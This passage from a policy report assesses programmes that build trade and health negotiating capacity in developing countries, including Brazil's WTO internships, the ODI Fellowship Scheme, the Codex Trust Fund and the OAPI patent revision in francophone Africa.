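| Netherlands traineeships | The Netherlands, through the WTO | WTO staff | Depends on whether their government has a job for them |

### Brazil's interns in Geneva

Brazil's programme grew out of two disputes in which it was the defendant. Canada challenged its subsidies to the aircraft maker Embraer in 1996, and the United States later brought a case over drug patents. Shaffer, Sanchez and Rosenberg (2008) spent four years studying Brazil's response for *The Trials of Winning at the WTO*, interviewing officials, lawyers and business people in Brazil, Geneva and Washington.

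In 2001 Brazil's foreign ministry set up a unit of five or six people in Brasília to handle trade disputes. The unit works out the legal arguments, supervises outside lawyers and represents the country at hearings. A council of six ministers decides whether to file a complaint. The company or trade association that stands to gain normally hires and pays the lawyers, usually from an American firm. Two or three people at the Geneva mission follow WTO meetings and submit the documents.

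At a conference in Rio de Janeiro in August 2002, Brazilian lawyers complained that only foreign firms were getting this work. Officials replied that the companies chose the firms, but said they would welcome more expertise among Brazilian lawyers. In January 2003 the Geneva mission began taking young lawyers as interns for four months at a time.

An association of large law firms and a trade law institute collected the applications and chose the interns with an economist at the mission. Each intern took leave from a firm, which typically covered the cost, and both intern and firm signed a confidentiality agreement with the government. Diplomats trained the interns, sent them to meetings and gave them research to do, often for disputes that Brazil had joined as a third party, of which there were 49 by the end of 2007. Disputes last much longer than the four-month internships, so former interns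 often kept working on one unpaid after returning to their firms. Some flew back to Geneva for the hearings.

Between 2003 and 2007, 53 lawyers from 38 firms took part in the mission's programme. The mission also accepted 18 people from other parts of government and five from industry associations. The dispute unit in Brasília and the embassy in Washington started similar programmes, which together had taken 28 interns by the end of 2007. One Brazilian representative said the aim was to "create a critical mass" of people who understood the system.

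The government gets free research, the firm gets a lawyer who knows the WTO, and the knowledge stays in Brazil without donor funding. But the design depends on firms expecting to profit, and fewer of them sent lawyers once they saw how small the market for WTO work was.

Private money also affects which cases a government brings and how it settles them. Brazil once complained about preferences that the EU gave to coffee from other countries. It settled for a larger import quota for its soluble coffee and agreed not to challenge that part of the scheme again. Shaffer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Brazil was only a third party when India challenged the same preferences, although the case mattered greatly to developing countries. Part of the dispute unit's job is to protect the wider national interest in such cases, so its officials need to understand the law as well as the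 lawyers they supervise do.

### What Brazil won and what the interns added

Brazil filed 23 complaints between 1995 and 2007, nine of them against the United States and six against the EU. It settled 12, and the other 11 ended in rulings that largely favoured Brazil. The best known were its challenges to American cotton subsidies and European sugar subsidies.

These victories gave Brazil more weight in the Doha Round. It led the G20, a group of developing countries in the farm trade talks, and joined the United States, the EU and India in the core group of negotiators. In December 2005, WTO ministers agreed to end export subsidies for farm products by 2013, subject to a final deal in the round. That is a step towards the fourth rung of the ladder of results, getting text adopted, although many other countries also wanted this.

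The interns deserve little credit for the victories, because Brazil had filed 22 of the 23 complaints, including those on cotton and sugar, before the first interns arrived. Some helped while the cases were under way, and one returned to Geneva for a hearing in the sugar case. But American law firms did most of the legal work, and the cotton growers' bill came to more than $1 million.

In disputes over poultry, Brazil also became the first developing country to have one of its own law firms work with the government on a WTO case through to a ruling, without American or European lawyers. Yet Ana Caetano, a Brazilian lawyer for the poultry exporters, had gained her experience at an American firm rather than at the mission.

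The interns' contribution is easier to see after 2003. When the EU questioned Brazil's ban on importing retreaded tyres, two years before its formal complaint, current and former interns helped the ministry research its defence. The ministry later hired an American firm for the case, this time with public money. Brazil lost because it had exempted some neighbouring countries and its courts had let in used tyres, but the judges accepted that a ban without such exceptions would be legal. Companies also hired former interns for the tyre case and for an arbitration over bananas in 2005.

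Shaffer and colleagues checked their interviews against documents where they could. But Sanchez and Rosenberg taught at a São Paulo law school that belonged to the network they describe, and Rosenberg was a partner in a law firm. Most of the people who praised the internships had run or benefited from them. The study is good evidence of how the system worked, but weaker evidence that the internships changed the outcome of any case.

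### Whether Brazil's size explains its success

Few countries could do what Brazil did. In 2006 it produced more than half of South America's economic output. Its three largest law firms each had more than 300 lawyers, so they could easily spare one for four months. Large companies and farm associations could pay for litigation, and Brazil had enough disputes to keep a specialist unit busy.

Shaffer and colleagues largely accept this objection. They even argue that Brazil made matters worse for smaller countries, because its American litigators and economists helped make WTO cases more technical and so more expensive. They think the Advisory Centre is the best hope for poorer members.

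But size does not explain why Brazil changed when it did. Brazil was already a large economy in 1995, when it first set up a formal body for ministries to agree on trade policy, yet it handled its early disputes case by case. The dispute unit and most of the big complaints came only after the Embraer and patent cases. Those cases alarmed companies as well as officials, so they may have caused both the reorganisation and the surge in complaints. Brazil probably responded because it was sued, and could afford to because its economy was large.

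Brazil also benefited from recruiting diplomats on merit and making its trade posts prestigious, which a small country can do too. Its diplomats had to pass a difficult entrance exam and complete two years of training, and three foreign ministers in a row had been ambassadors to the WTO or its predecessor.

The 2009 blog post *What Lies Behind Brazil's Success at the WTO?* raised another possibility, that Brazil won because it had solid cases rather than because it had resources. Eleven favourable rulings out of eleven suggest that the cases were strong. However, choosing strong cases depends partly on having officials who can recognise weak ones, so the two explanations are difficult to separate. Bahri (2016), in *Handling WTO disputes with the private sector*, treats Brazil's cooperation with business as a strategy that other developing countries can learn from.

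The cheapest parts of the system are the easiest to copy. A small government can give exporters one official to contact, require its ministries to agree before it files a complaint, and send interns to its mission for four months. It will usually need a donor to pay for the placements because it has no large law firms to do so. The interns will also need work when they come home, which a donor cannot easily supply.

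Keeping its experts is still a problem for Brazil. Its diplomats change posts every two or three years, and Shaffer and colleagues warned that officials who did not know the subject could replace trained ones. Schöfer (2023), in *From Developing Country Leader to Flexible Negotiator*, reports that Brazil no longer leads the developing countries as it did in the early years of the negotiations, and that the G20 group has disappeared from the talks. Because this was a change of strategy, it does not show that Brazil's expertise had faded. But an evaluator who measured success by Brazil's leadership of the group would have reached a different verdict in 2005 than in 2023.

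### Hub and Spokes

When a country has no law firms or companies to pay for expertise, a donor can send an adviser. In the early 2000s, governments in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific had to negotiate in the Doha Round and agree new trade deals with the EU at the same time. In response, the European Commission, the Commonwealth Secretariat and the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie, a group of French-speaking countries, launched the Hub & Spokes programme in 2004, according to a blog about the programme (Hub & Spokes, 2011). The "spokes" are trade advisers in national ministries, and the "hubs" are advisers in regional organisations. They train officials, help them negotiate and apply trade agreements, and build contacts between countries.

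In May 2013, the EU committed €12 million to a second phase of the Hub & Spokes project, planned to last six years. The Commonwealth Secretariat added €2.5 million and the Francophonie €1.2 million, according to OACPS's *Hub & Spokes Project*. The Commonwealth reports that 43 advisers worked in 28 countries during the final phase. If all the funding went to that phase, it comes to about €365,000 per adviser, including training and other costs.

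The EU was the advisers' main funder and also the other party in some of the negotiations they were meant to help with. Critics saw the same conflict of interest in other donor-paid consultants. The two other organisations stood between the EU and the advisers, which should have reduced the conflict. The Commonwealth Secretariat's study of small states recommended this kind of arrangement, but the Secretariat was not a neutral judge of it.

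The number of advisers shows how many posts the programme filled, but it is little evidence of what the ministries could do afterwards. The clearest sign of lasting value would be a ministry paying to keep its adviser or hiring a local official for the same job. After the final phase ended, the Commonwealth kept supporting trade work through the African Union Commission and the Pacific Islands Forum Secretariat until June 2020, and was planning a similar project. This continued support could mean that the advisers were useful, but also that the ministries still could not manage without them.

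### The ODI Fellowship Scheme

ODI, a British think tank, has placed young economists and statisticians in the governments of poorer countries since 1963. The host ministry employs each Fellow for two years and pays what a local official with the same qualifications would earn. ODI tops up the salary to £21,000 in the first year and £23,000 in the second, and provides insurance and allowances for housing and travel.

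From 2015 to 2020, ODI sent 266 Fellows to 37 countries on a budget of about £23 million, or roughly £86,000 per Fellow. The British government paid 86% of the budget. The governments of Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Timor-Leste have paid the full cost of Fellows, which is better evidence of demand than a satisfaction survey, but does not show that they had learned to do the work without foreign economists.

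St Clair, Agusti Strid and colleagues at the consultancy Ecorys evaluated the scheme for the British foreign ministry in 2020 and 2021. They surveyed 281 Fellows and 142 supervisors, conducted 120 interviews and studied four countries more closely. They used contribution analysis to judge whether the Fellows had plausibly helped. ODI's staff suggested some of the interviewees, so the evaluators asked the ministry for other names to reduce bias.

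Fellows modelled the effects of possible trade agreements for Ghana, supported Vanuatu in trade talks with New Caledonia and helped it join the WTO. One negotiated a 30-year port concession worth $300 million for Timor-Leste. Others drafted laws, prepared budgets and built databases.

St Clair and colleagues found strong evidence that ODI Fellows had improved policies by working on them directly. They found only tentative evidence that Fellows' colleagues later wrote better policies themselves, and "only modest evidence" that the benefits could last. Many trained colleagues soon left, and ODI made little consistent effort to check what remained after a Fellow left.

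One reason is that ODI and the British government had not settled what the Fellows were for. ODI's official aim was to supply economists where a government lacked them, while the British government wanted the Fellows to train local staff. These aims compete for a Fellow's time. A ministry with a budget due next week will want the Fellow to write it, and a Fellow who spends the week teaching a colleague to do so will produce less that year.

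Ecorys' summary of its findings, *Evaluation of the ODI Fellowship Scheme* (2021), describes exceptions in which Fellows left both a working system and people who used it. One Fellow joined Uganda's new debt management department in 2015, when it had few trained staff or established procedures. In the first year the Fellow built a database and worked with the central bank on the market for government debt. In the second, the Fellow taught colleagues to use the new systems and gave weekly classes. By the end, the department no longer needed a Fellow. In Myanmar, two Fellows helped a state government design a new formula for property tax. Local revenue from the tax tripled, and officials were still using the formula when the evaluators visited.

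Many hosts did not give Fellows this kind of role. Poor management by the host was the most common obstacle, and in 12 countries at least half of the Fellows who answered the survey called it a significant constraint. Some had too little work when they arrived. Of nine Fellows sent to Nigeria from 2015, four left early and ODI moved another. Rwanda received 19, and only three left early. Brazil's interns, by contrast, joined an office with ongoing disputes and a specialist to supervise them.

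Ecorys suggests judging the scheme as an investor judges a portfolio, where a few great successes can make up for many failures. In Rwanda, for example, a Fellow helped show that the government had overestimated future demand for electricity, and the government then halved its target for investment in power stations. The argument is reasonable if the Fellow's analysis caused the change, but the government might have discovered the error anyway. A fair assessment also has to include the failures, but ODI did not systematically study why placements ended early.

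More than 80% of Fellows go on to work in development, many of them for international banks, UN agencies and donor governments. This fulfils the scheme's second official aim, to give young economists experience. But it also means the person who learns most about a ministry usually takes that knowledge elsewhere, whereas Brazil's interns went back to Brazilian firms.

The scheme has continued on a smaller scale. ODI (2023) listed 41 Fellows in 18 countries in January of that year. The scheme is recruiting for 2026–2028 (ODI Global, *ODI Fellowship Scheme 2026*). Its current British grant is due to close at the end of December 2026 (ODI Global, *FCDO support to Fellowship Scheme 2022 to 2025*), and the scheme, which is more than 60 years old, still depends on finding another.

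### Placements at the WTO and in Geneva missions

The WTO's schemes place people from developing countries in Geneva instead of sending foreign experts to their capitals. CUTS International's *Trade-related Technical Assistance to Developing Countries for WTO Negotiations* (2020) describes the main ones. France and Ireland pay for interns from developing countries to work in their home country's mission, which is the closest equivalent to Brazil's programme available to a country without rich law firms. The Netherlands pays for trainees to work in the WTO's secretariat. The WTO also funds interns for missions that coordinate a negotiating group, such as the LDC Group, and China has paid for interns from the least developed countries to work on the admission of new members.

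These placements build different skills. An intern in a mission learns to represent a government and adds to a delegation that may have only two or three people. A trainee in the secretariat sees how the organisation works and meets the officials who run it, but cannot argue for any country. An intern with a group coordinator helps many governments at once, but that benefit disappears quickly if the coordinating role passes to another mission and the intern does not move with it.

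All of these schemes should leave more knowledge in the country than a foreign adviser would, because the interns come from there. That depends on whether they return to a relevant job. A Brazilian lawyer had a firm to go back to, but an intern with a short contract in Geneva may not have a post in the trade ministry. The most useful figure would be the share of former interns who still work on trade for their government three or five years later. The WTO instead relies partly on supervisors' assessments of performance during the placement. For placements at AI safety institutes, the most useful figure would likewise be the share of people still doing related work for their government years later.

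The Dutch foreign ministry's evaluation department (IOB) examined the traineeships in *Better Ways of Trading* (2017), its review of the €162.3 million that the Netherlands spent on support for trade policy and regulation from 2007 to 2016. The evaluators looked at programmes that accounted for 79% of this spending, including the Advisory Centre. They asked whether the programmes had delivered what they promised, and then whether this was likely to have increased trade.

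Their answer to the first question was generally positive. On the second, they judged that better trade policy and negotiating skills probably had a positive effect on trade, but that the effect was "difficult to determine". They did not try to attribute changes in trade to the support, because too many other things affect trade. The same ministry's study of the Quaker programme had much the same difficulty 13 years earlier.

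The Dutch test was also demanding for a traineeship. A former trainee could win a useful exemption for a country whose exports then fall because of a drought, and exports could rise for reasons unrelated to the negotiators. Records of who tabled which proposal, such as those the WTO keeps, would be closer to what the trainees were supposed to influence.

Since then, the WTO has had to cut its training. In mid-April 2025, a cash crisis led it to suspend most face-to-face courses, according to its report on technical assistance that year. Resources for the year fell by 35%, and the number of officials trained fell by 31%, from 19,000 to just over 13,000. Only 19% of activities other than online courses took place entirely in person. The WTO says the placement schemes still stayed at record levels. Donors who fund particular schemes may have protected them from the cuts, since the lasting decline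 has been in donations that the WTO can spend as it likes.

The WTO calls its results resilient because it fully or partly met 80% of its targets with about a third less money, compared with 82% the year before. But many of the targets may depend little on the training. One indicator is how often the countries that receive support question other members' trade rules. In 2025 they raised three-quarters of the new concerns about food safety and animal and plant health measures. Their governments may have raised those concerns because their exporters were losing sales, and officials trained years earlier may have written them. These countries did submit fewer substantive documents, but one year is too short to tell whether the funding cuts were responsible.

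## Funded seats and diplomacy courses in global health

For food safety, World Trade Organization rules refer governments to the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international food standards. In 1963, two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), created the commission that writes these standards. In 2004 they opened the Codex Trust Fund to bring officials from poorer countries to the commission's meetings. The fund mainly paid for travel until 2016. From then on it mainly paid for work inside national food safety bodies, and by late 2025 it was closing for lack of money.

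### How governments write food standards

Codex standards are voluntary, but the WTO uses them as benchmarks in trade negotiations and disputes. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) explains that this can turn a minimum standard into a maximum, because a country with stricter rules than Codex risks a trade dispute. Many poorer countries also copy the standards word for word into national law. *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You* adds that many regional and bilateral trade agreements refer to Codex. A government that never attends Codex meetings can therefore end up applying rules that other governments wrote.

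Any member can propose a standard. If the commission agrees to start work, a member or a small group writes a draft. A specialist committee, such as the one on food hygiene, revises it after each of two rounds of written comments, and the commission adopts the final text by consensus. An FAO report on participation in standard-setting notes that silence at this last stage counts as acceptance.

A country could do much of this by email, but only if it has a working system at home. Each member has a "contact point", an office that receives drafts and passes them to the right ministries. FAO encourages members to set up a national committee of officials, scientists, food companies and consumer groups. The committee works out how a draft would affect the country's food production and trade, and collects data to support the country's position. Where these bodies barely function, nobody responds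 to the drafts.

Attendance still matters because delegates can respond to one another only in the room, as FAO's *Report on Codex Alimentarius and Food Safety in the Region* (2010) notes. The report also records members' complaints about visas and late documents in French and Spanish. Some working groups met in person, and even fewer developing countries attended those than the formal sessions.

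Before the fund existed, many members did not attend Codex meetings. *Comments Submitted to the Independent Evaluation of the Codex Alimentarius*, by the American advocacy group IATP, reported that fewer than half of the nearly 170 members had sent delegations to the latest commission meeting, and that fewer than a quarter took part in most committee meetings.

### Paying for travel from 2004 to 2015

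The fund divided its money by national income and limited how long each country could receive it. A WHO official described the formula to the commission in 2009:

| Country group | Share of the fund | Years of support |
|---|---|---|
| Least developed and other low-income countries | 60% | 7 |
| Lower middle-income countries | 30% | 5 |
| Upper middle-income countries | 10% | 3 or 4 |

By the end of 2015, the Codex Trust Fund had paid for more than 2,300 participants and trained over 1,200 people, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*.

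Some members of the Codex commission wanted the fund to pay for regional training and to strengthen contact points and national committees, while others wanted it to pay only for attendance, according to an FAO record of one commission meeting. Latin American and Caribbean delegations, meeting in Acapulco in 2008, also wanted it to pay only for attendance. They complained that the formula favoured other regions, and that late approval of travel had repeatedly doubled the price of air tickets.

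The same delegations asked for a proper study of the fund's effect on participation, covering at least one or two years from before the fund began. The secretariat's analysis covered only the previous 12 months, so nobody could tell whether the funded countries would have come anyway.

According to FAO, the share of the region's countries attending the annual commission meeting rose from 58% in 2006 to 61% in 2007 and 67% in 2008, then fell back to 58% in 2009. A study that ended in 2008 would have found steady growth and missed the reversal. Committee meetings drew fewer countries, typically six or seven of the region's 33 in the year to July 2008. Over two years, Brazil attended 35 of 38 Codex meetings, while Cuba, the most regular Caribbean participant, attended 19.

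Evaluators reviewed the whole fund between June 2014 and February 2015 (WHO, 2025). They concluded that it had substantially increased participation, according to *Public health round-up* (2015), a news column in WHO's journal. This is plausible because the fund had paid for thousands of trips, but the WTO's use of Codex standards had also given every exporting country a reason to attend.

The time limits offered a better test than the total. An upper middle-income country that joined in 2004 would have lost its support by about 2008, so the evaluators could have checked six more years of attendance lists for it. The share of countries that kept coming at their own expense would be direct evidence on the top rung of the ladder of results, what a country can do without support. It would also separate countries that had learned to value attending from those that came only because the trip was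 funded.

### Who sat in the seats

Attendance at the Codex nutrition committee suggests that the increase did not bring equality. Boatwright and colleagues counted the delegations at its annual meetings from 2015 to 2019, which covered the last year of the first fund and the early years of its successor. On average, 68 of the 189 members attended, including about 30 high-income countries and fewer than five low-income countries. These proportions barely changed over the period. The World Bank then classed roughly 30 countries as low-income, so only about one in seven of them attended.

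A poor country with money for one or two trips might sensibly choose the committee on pesticide residues or food hygiene over the nutrition committee, so its attendance at the nutrition committee may understate its participation elsewhere. But *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* also found that richer countries took part more in the nutrition committee from 2009 to 2019, despite the fund.

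Counting countries also does not show whose interests the delegates represented. Food companies supplied 28.5% of national delegates to the committee, more than health ministries (21.9%). In 74 countries' delegations, at least half the members came from industry, and in at least four the only delegate was an industry representative. Paying for a health official to attend may therefore matter even when the country would have sent someone anyway.

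The delegates used their seats in the committee's long argument over "follow-up formula", milk products for older babies and toddlers. Companies often sell these products under nearly the same name and label as infant formula, with a 1, 2 or 3 to show the age group. Health campaigners call this cross-promotion, because it advertises infant formula even in countries that ban such advertising. Kenya and Tanzania said similar labels had led to babies being fed unsuitable products.

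Several African delegations wanted the new Codex standard to prohibit cross-promotion by name. Burkina Faso called it "purely and simply, a commercial strategy that compromises consumers." The United States, the EU and industry groups objected that Codex had no definition of the term, or that a ban would be too prescriptive. In 2019, after another Codex committee agreed that the term lacked a clear definition, Australia proposed different wording. Eleven countries, including Botswana, Burkina Faso, Kenya, Mali, Niger and Senegal, then dropped their support for naming cross-promotion.

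Norway and Switzerland changed position at the same time as the six African delegations, which makes it less likely that the African delegations simply gave in to stronger countries. The committee removed the term but still prohibited cross-promotional images, text, statements and numbers on products for babies aged 6 to 12 months. The African delegations had argued their case and got a narrower version of what they wanted. They may have made a sensible trade, or they may have lacked the lawyers to propose a definition of their own. Interviews with the delegates could show which.

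The argument over protein levels in the same standard depended more on evidence. Supporters of a lower minimum relied on research on European infants. Opponents, including Tanzania and Kenya, replied that this research was not relevant where diets contained little high-quality protein. A country that can present measurements from its own clinics has a better chance of winning such an argument, but travel funding does not cover collecting them.

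### From seats to national committees

FAO and WHO drew a similar conclusion when they designed the second fund, which they planned to run from 2016 to 2027 with $3.3 million a year. Catherine Mulholland, who managed the fund at WHO, said that the first fund had made countries aware of Codex by bringing them to meetings. The remaining barriers were within countries, where national Codex bodies worked poorly, politicians gave them little support, and officials did not understand how the process could benefit their country.

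The second fund therefore paid for projects lasting up to three years. WHO's *How much funding can be applied for?* sets the limit at $150,000 for a single country. Countries that applied together received less each. A group of four, for example, could get about $411,000, or $103,000 per country. A call for applications on the website Funds for Individuals lists permitted uses, including training, written procedures for Codex work at home and travel for up to two delegates. Countries could also hire an expert to coach officials before, during and after a committee session, similar to the mentoring IIED gives new climate negotiators.

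The fund started 43 projects involving 62 countries. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* says that the projects led poorer countries to propose more work, present more national positions and submit more data. Those would be gains on the second and third rungs of the ladder, speaking and tabling text. But this is the organisers' own account, and it gives no figures for proposals or comments before and after a project.

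The best-documented gains are domestic. FAO (2026) credits the fund with helping the Maldives improve its food safety system and names the adoption of the country's first Food Safety Act as a key achievement. The law does not show that the Maldives has influenced an international standard, but it may be a useful first step. *Embed Multisectoral Governance Mechanisms in the Pandemic Instrument for One Health Action* notes an argument that countries unable to apply Codex standards often cannot take part in setting them. If so, countries may need some of the skills on the fifth rung, applying rules at home, before they can manage the third.

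Three years and $150,000 may be too little to change a ministry. The small grants in the GEF climate project worked best where a country could add them to work already under way. Projects may also need follow-up after they end. The Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF) supports food safety and animal and plant health projects in developing countries. A review of evaluations for the STDF concluded that more could be done to follow up on individual projects and share their lessons.

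The second fund depended entirely on donors, and they stopped giving enough. Food Safety News' *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (2025) reported "serious financial constraints". According to Codex Alimentarius' *CCEXEC89 / The Executive Committee sets the stage for the Commission*, the commission's executive committee noted in November 2025 that the fund was being phased out, about two years early. The committee recommended asking members how else to support the countries the fund had served. At a meeting described by STDF (2026), FAO said the STDF could not replace the fund, which was specifically designed to strengthen national Codex institutions.

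Researchers could use the closure to measure what the projects achieved. Codex reports list everyone who attends, and the secretariat compiles members' written comments, so researchers could count each country's attendance and comments before, during and after its project. They could also compare countries whose projects started early with those whose projects started late. All 62 countries chose to apply, so they are keener than average, but this comparison would partly correct for that. The most interesting years would be 2027 and 2028, when there will be no funding.

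### Health diplomacy courses

The nutrition committee's figures are also evidence of a gap that diplomacy courses are meant to fill. Health officials know the medicine but often have little experience of negotiating, while diplomats and trade officials usually have the opposite problem. In 2007 the Graduate Institute in Geneva began a short executive course in global health diplomacy that taught the two groups together, partly through simulated negotiations. Similar courses followed in other countries, and WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office began holding regional seminars in 2012.

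Training health and foreign ministry officials together makes sense, because officials who know their counterparts should find it easier to agree on instructions before a meeting. But end-of-course surveys of participants' satisfaction or confidence have the same weakness as the WTO's satisfaction scores.

Organisers could learn more by looking for former participants in the published delegate lists of the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members. But many of them would have attended without the course. If a course has more good applicants than places, the organisers could choose among them by lottery and follow both groups. A difference in how often the two groups attend, speak or submit text would then be evidence of the course's effect, which few programmes for negotiators can offer.

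### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, is harder to use as a test of training or funded travel, because poorer countries had something rich countries needed. Vaccine makers start from samples or genetic sequences of a new pathogen, and an outbreak may begin in a country that cannot make vaccines.

In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu from WHO's laboratories because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. In 2011 WHO's members adopted a framework under which vaccine makers that receive pandemic flu samples promise something in return, such as donating part of their production. Indonesia's bargaining power came from controlling the samples, not from a course, although legal advice may have helped turn that power into workable text.

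In the talks on the wider agreement, the African Group worked alongside the Group for Equity, an alliance of developing countries from several regions. Both groups wanted countries that shared pathogens to be guaranteed some of the resulting products. Countries with large drug industries wanted fast access to pathogens and resisted binding duties on companies. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, helped African negotiators prepare common positions.

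The final text says that in a pandemic, participating manufacturers will aim to make 20% of their production of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as they produce it. They will donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. The October 2023 negotiating text had asked for a minimum of 20%, half of it donated. Over the next 18 months the developing countries kept the donation, but the 20% minimum became a target. By then they were defending an earlier gain, but that is still a real result because a less united group might have lost more.

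The agreement's provisions on technology transfer offer a rough way to separate the effect of skill from that of bargaining power. The same delegates, with the same advisers, also wanted companies to share the know-how for making vaccines, but on this issue they had no samples to withhold, and the text leaves such transfers to mutually agreed terms. They did better where they controlled something others wanted, which suggests that bargaining power mattered more than support. The comparison is imperfect, because companies may resist giving up know-how more strongly than giving up doses. Support may also have helped the countries stay united long enough to use their power.

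The promise of 20% depends on an annex that will set out how the sharing system works. The 2025 assembly asked a working group to prepare the annex for the May 2026 assembly. The agreement cannot open for signature until the assembly adopts the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

One of the hardest questions for the annex is how to treat genetic sequences. In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa quickly shared sequences of the Omicron variant of the Covid virus, and other governments responded by banning travel from southern Africa. A government can withhold physical samples, but it has little left to bargain with once a sequence is in a shared database. The poorer countries' advantage therefore depends on whether the annex attaches obligations to the use of sequences as well as samples.

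## Technical assistance and patent law in francophone Africa

Most of the programmes described so far struggled to show that they had changed any rule. In francophone Africa, outside advisers clearly helped change the law, but the change was arguably bad for the countries they advised. In 1999, governments there adopted a shared law on patents, copyright and plant varieties that was stricter than TRIPS required. Most of them were also poor enough that TRIPS gave them several more years to comply.

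### One law for 16 countries

The African Intellectual Property Organization (OAPI, from its French name) acts as the patent office for all its members. A company applies once and gets a patent valid in every member country. OAPI's founding treaty, the Bangui Agreement of 1977, automatically becomes national law when a country ratifies it, so one revision can change the law in all of them.

Fifteen countries signed a revised agreement in February 1999, and Equatorial Guinea joined the next year. Twelve of the 16 were least developed countries. The revision took effect in 2002.

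| Subject | What TRIPS allowed an LDC | Revised Bangui Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drug patents | None until 2006, later extended to 2016 | 20 years |
| Compulsory licences | Government chooses the grounds | Fewer grounds, and other manufacturers must go to court |
| Parallel imports | From anywhere | Only from other OAPI members |
| Copyright in books | Author's life plus 50 years | Author's life plus 70 years |
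| New plant varieties | Any effective system | 25 years, following a 1991 convention that limits farmers' freedom to save and exchange seed |

Under the import rule, Togo could import the HIV drug Combivir from Senegal but not from India. In 2002, a tablet cost $1.96 in Togo, $0.94 in Senegal and $0.65 in India, so Togo's cheapest legal source charged 45% more than the Indian price.

The revision did use some of the freedom in TRIPS, for example by excluding methods of medical treatment from patents. But the LDCs took on drug patents about 14 years before the deadline, which WTO members have since moved to 2033. Five of the 12 ratified after the Doha Declaration had given them the extra time, including Togo about two weeks later. Changing course later was also difficult because the WTO's general extension for LDCs did not let them weaken protection they already gave.

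Foreign companies had the most to gain. They filed more than 90% of the 341 patent applications that OAPI received in 1999.

### Who wrote the revision

Deere (2009) gives the fullest account in *La mise en application de l'Accord sur les ADPIC en Afrique francophone*, the French version of a chapter from her book *The Implementation Game*. OAPI's secretariat hired Denis Ekani, who had run the organisation from 1965 to 1984, to write the text. It had advertised the job in newspapers but appointed Ekani before the application deadline.

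Ekani worked on the drafts in 1996 and 1997 with help from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the French patent office and UPOV. WIPO is the UN agency that runs many international patent and copyright treaties, and UPOV is the organisation behind the 1991 plant convention. The French office also hired a consultant to help with the legal drafting.

Experts from member countries discussed the drafts at four meetings in 1997 and 1998, and officials from the national patent offices approved the final text. Deere found no sign of formal negotiation between the governments, written comments from them, public consultation or a study of the likely costs and benefits. At most about ten academics in the region worked on these questions, and four member countries were in civil war or political turmoil.

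UPOV had a direct interest in the revision, which required every OAPI member to join its 1991 convention. Only 11 countries had ratified the convention, none of them a developing country. Shortly before the signing, UPOV, WIPO and the WTO held a workshop in Geneva where they presented the convention as the fastest and most suitable way to meet the TRIPS rules on plants.

African governments already had an alternative. The Organisation of African Unity (OAU), the forerunner of the African Union, had drafted a model law that gave more weight to farmers' rights, and heads of state had endorsed it in 1998. Its supporters then lost time looking for money to translate it into French.

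### Why patent offices followed the advice

Some national patent offices had only three employees, and the rest of the government took little interest in them. State funding often covered only salaries, so the offices depended on foreign donors and on OAPI, which paid about $250,000 per country. OAPI itself earned about 95% of its income from patent and trademark fees, mostly paid by foreign companies. Member states paid no annual contribution, so they could not control the secretariat by withholding money.

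WIPO and the French and European patent offices trained the staff through seminars, placements and study visits. According to Deere, the training promoted early compliance with TRIPS and the value of strong protection, and left officials knowing little about the exceptions. In 2006, none of the officials interviewed from three national offices knew that in 2005 the WTO had extended the general deadline for LDCs to 2013.

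Patent officials who wanted a trip or a job from WIPO also had a personal reason not to oppose its advice, even if nobody asked for anything in return. The best-paid officials earned less than $3,000 a year. WIPO paid for them to attend its two-week annual assembly in Geneva, and the daily allowances for that one trip came to nearly a year's salary. Some also hoped for a job at WIPO.

The African diplomats who argued about TRIPS in Geneva knew more about its exceptions than the patent officials their governments sent to WIPO, and the two groups rarely met. As a result, the same governments asked for more flexible rules at the WTO while giving up flexibility at home.

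### Health ministries joined too late

Patent offices mostly belonged to ministries of trade or industry, and health ministries played no real part in the drafting. The debate about medicines began in February 2000, a year after the signing, when Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), WHO and UNAIDS sent a joint mission to the region. MSF warned that the price of essential drugs could rise tenfold or twentyfold.

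In April 2001, MSF brought together 13 ministers and 30 officials from health and trade ministries, who called for amendments. OAPI's secretariat told the public that MSF and UNAIDS were wrong and that members could still issue compulsory licences. Only the health ministries of Cameroon and Senegal publicly backed the campaign, and they could not persuade the trade and patent officials in their own governments.

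The ministers on OAPI's governing council seldom knew the subject. They took turns attending, and their patent staff, who met a week earlier, did not sit beside them. The secretariat prepared the agenda and proposed the decisions.

Nobody has measured how much the revision harmed patients. Some observers expected the harm to be small because governments had little capacity to enforce the agreement and already imported medicines in breach of it. The promised benefits are also hard to find. Foreign investment in the region, excluding oil, did not change much between 2002 and 2007.

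### Where reform went more slowly

English-speaking African countries were more cautious about intellectual property rights over plants. Their regional patent organisation, ARIPO, announced at about the time of the Bangui signing that its members would follow the OAU and not endorse any particular system. ARIPO's members kept their own patent laws, so no single text could change the rules in all of them. WIPO worked closely with both ARIPO and OAPI, so its assistance alone cannot explain why they differed. OAPI's members also relied on French aid and legal advice, which may explain part of the difference.

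Copyright is a better comparison because it involves the same countries and the same adviser. OAPI's members had to update their own copyright laws, and WIPO wrote draft laws for Congo, Guinea and Mali and advised several others. By the end of 2007, only three of the 16 members had brought their laws into line with the revised agreement, although local people, such as musicians and writers, stood to gain most in this area. WIPO's advice therefore seems to have had the greatest effect when it went through one regional secretariat.

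The pooled approach that served the LDC Group well in the climate talks therefore risks letting a few experts commit many countries to rules that their governments have not examined. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Disparities Seen In Developing Countries TRIPS Implementation* (2007), Boumediene Mahi, an Algerian diplomat who coordinated the African Group at WIPO, complained that countries sometimes had to apply OAPI's decisions without any chance to discuss them at home.

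### The case for the advisers

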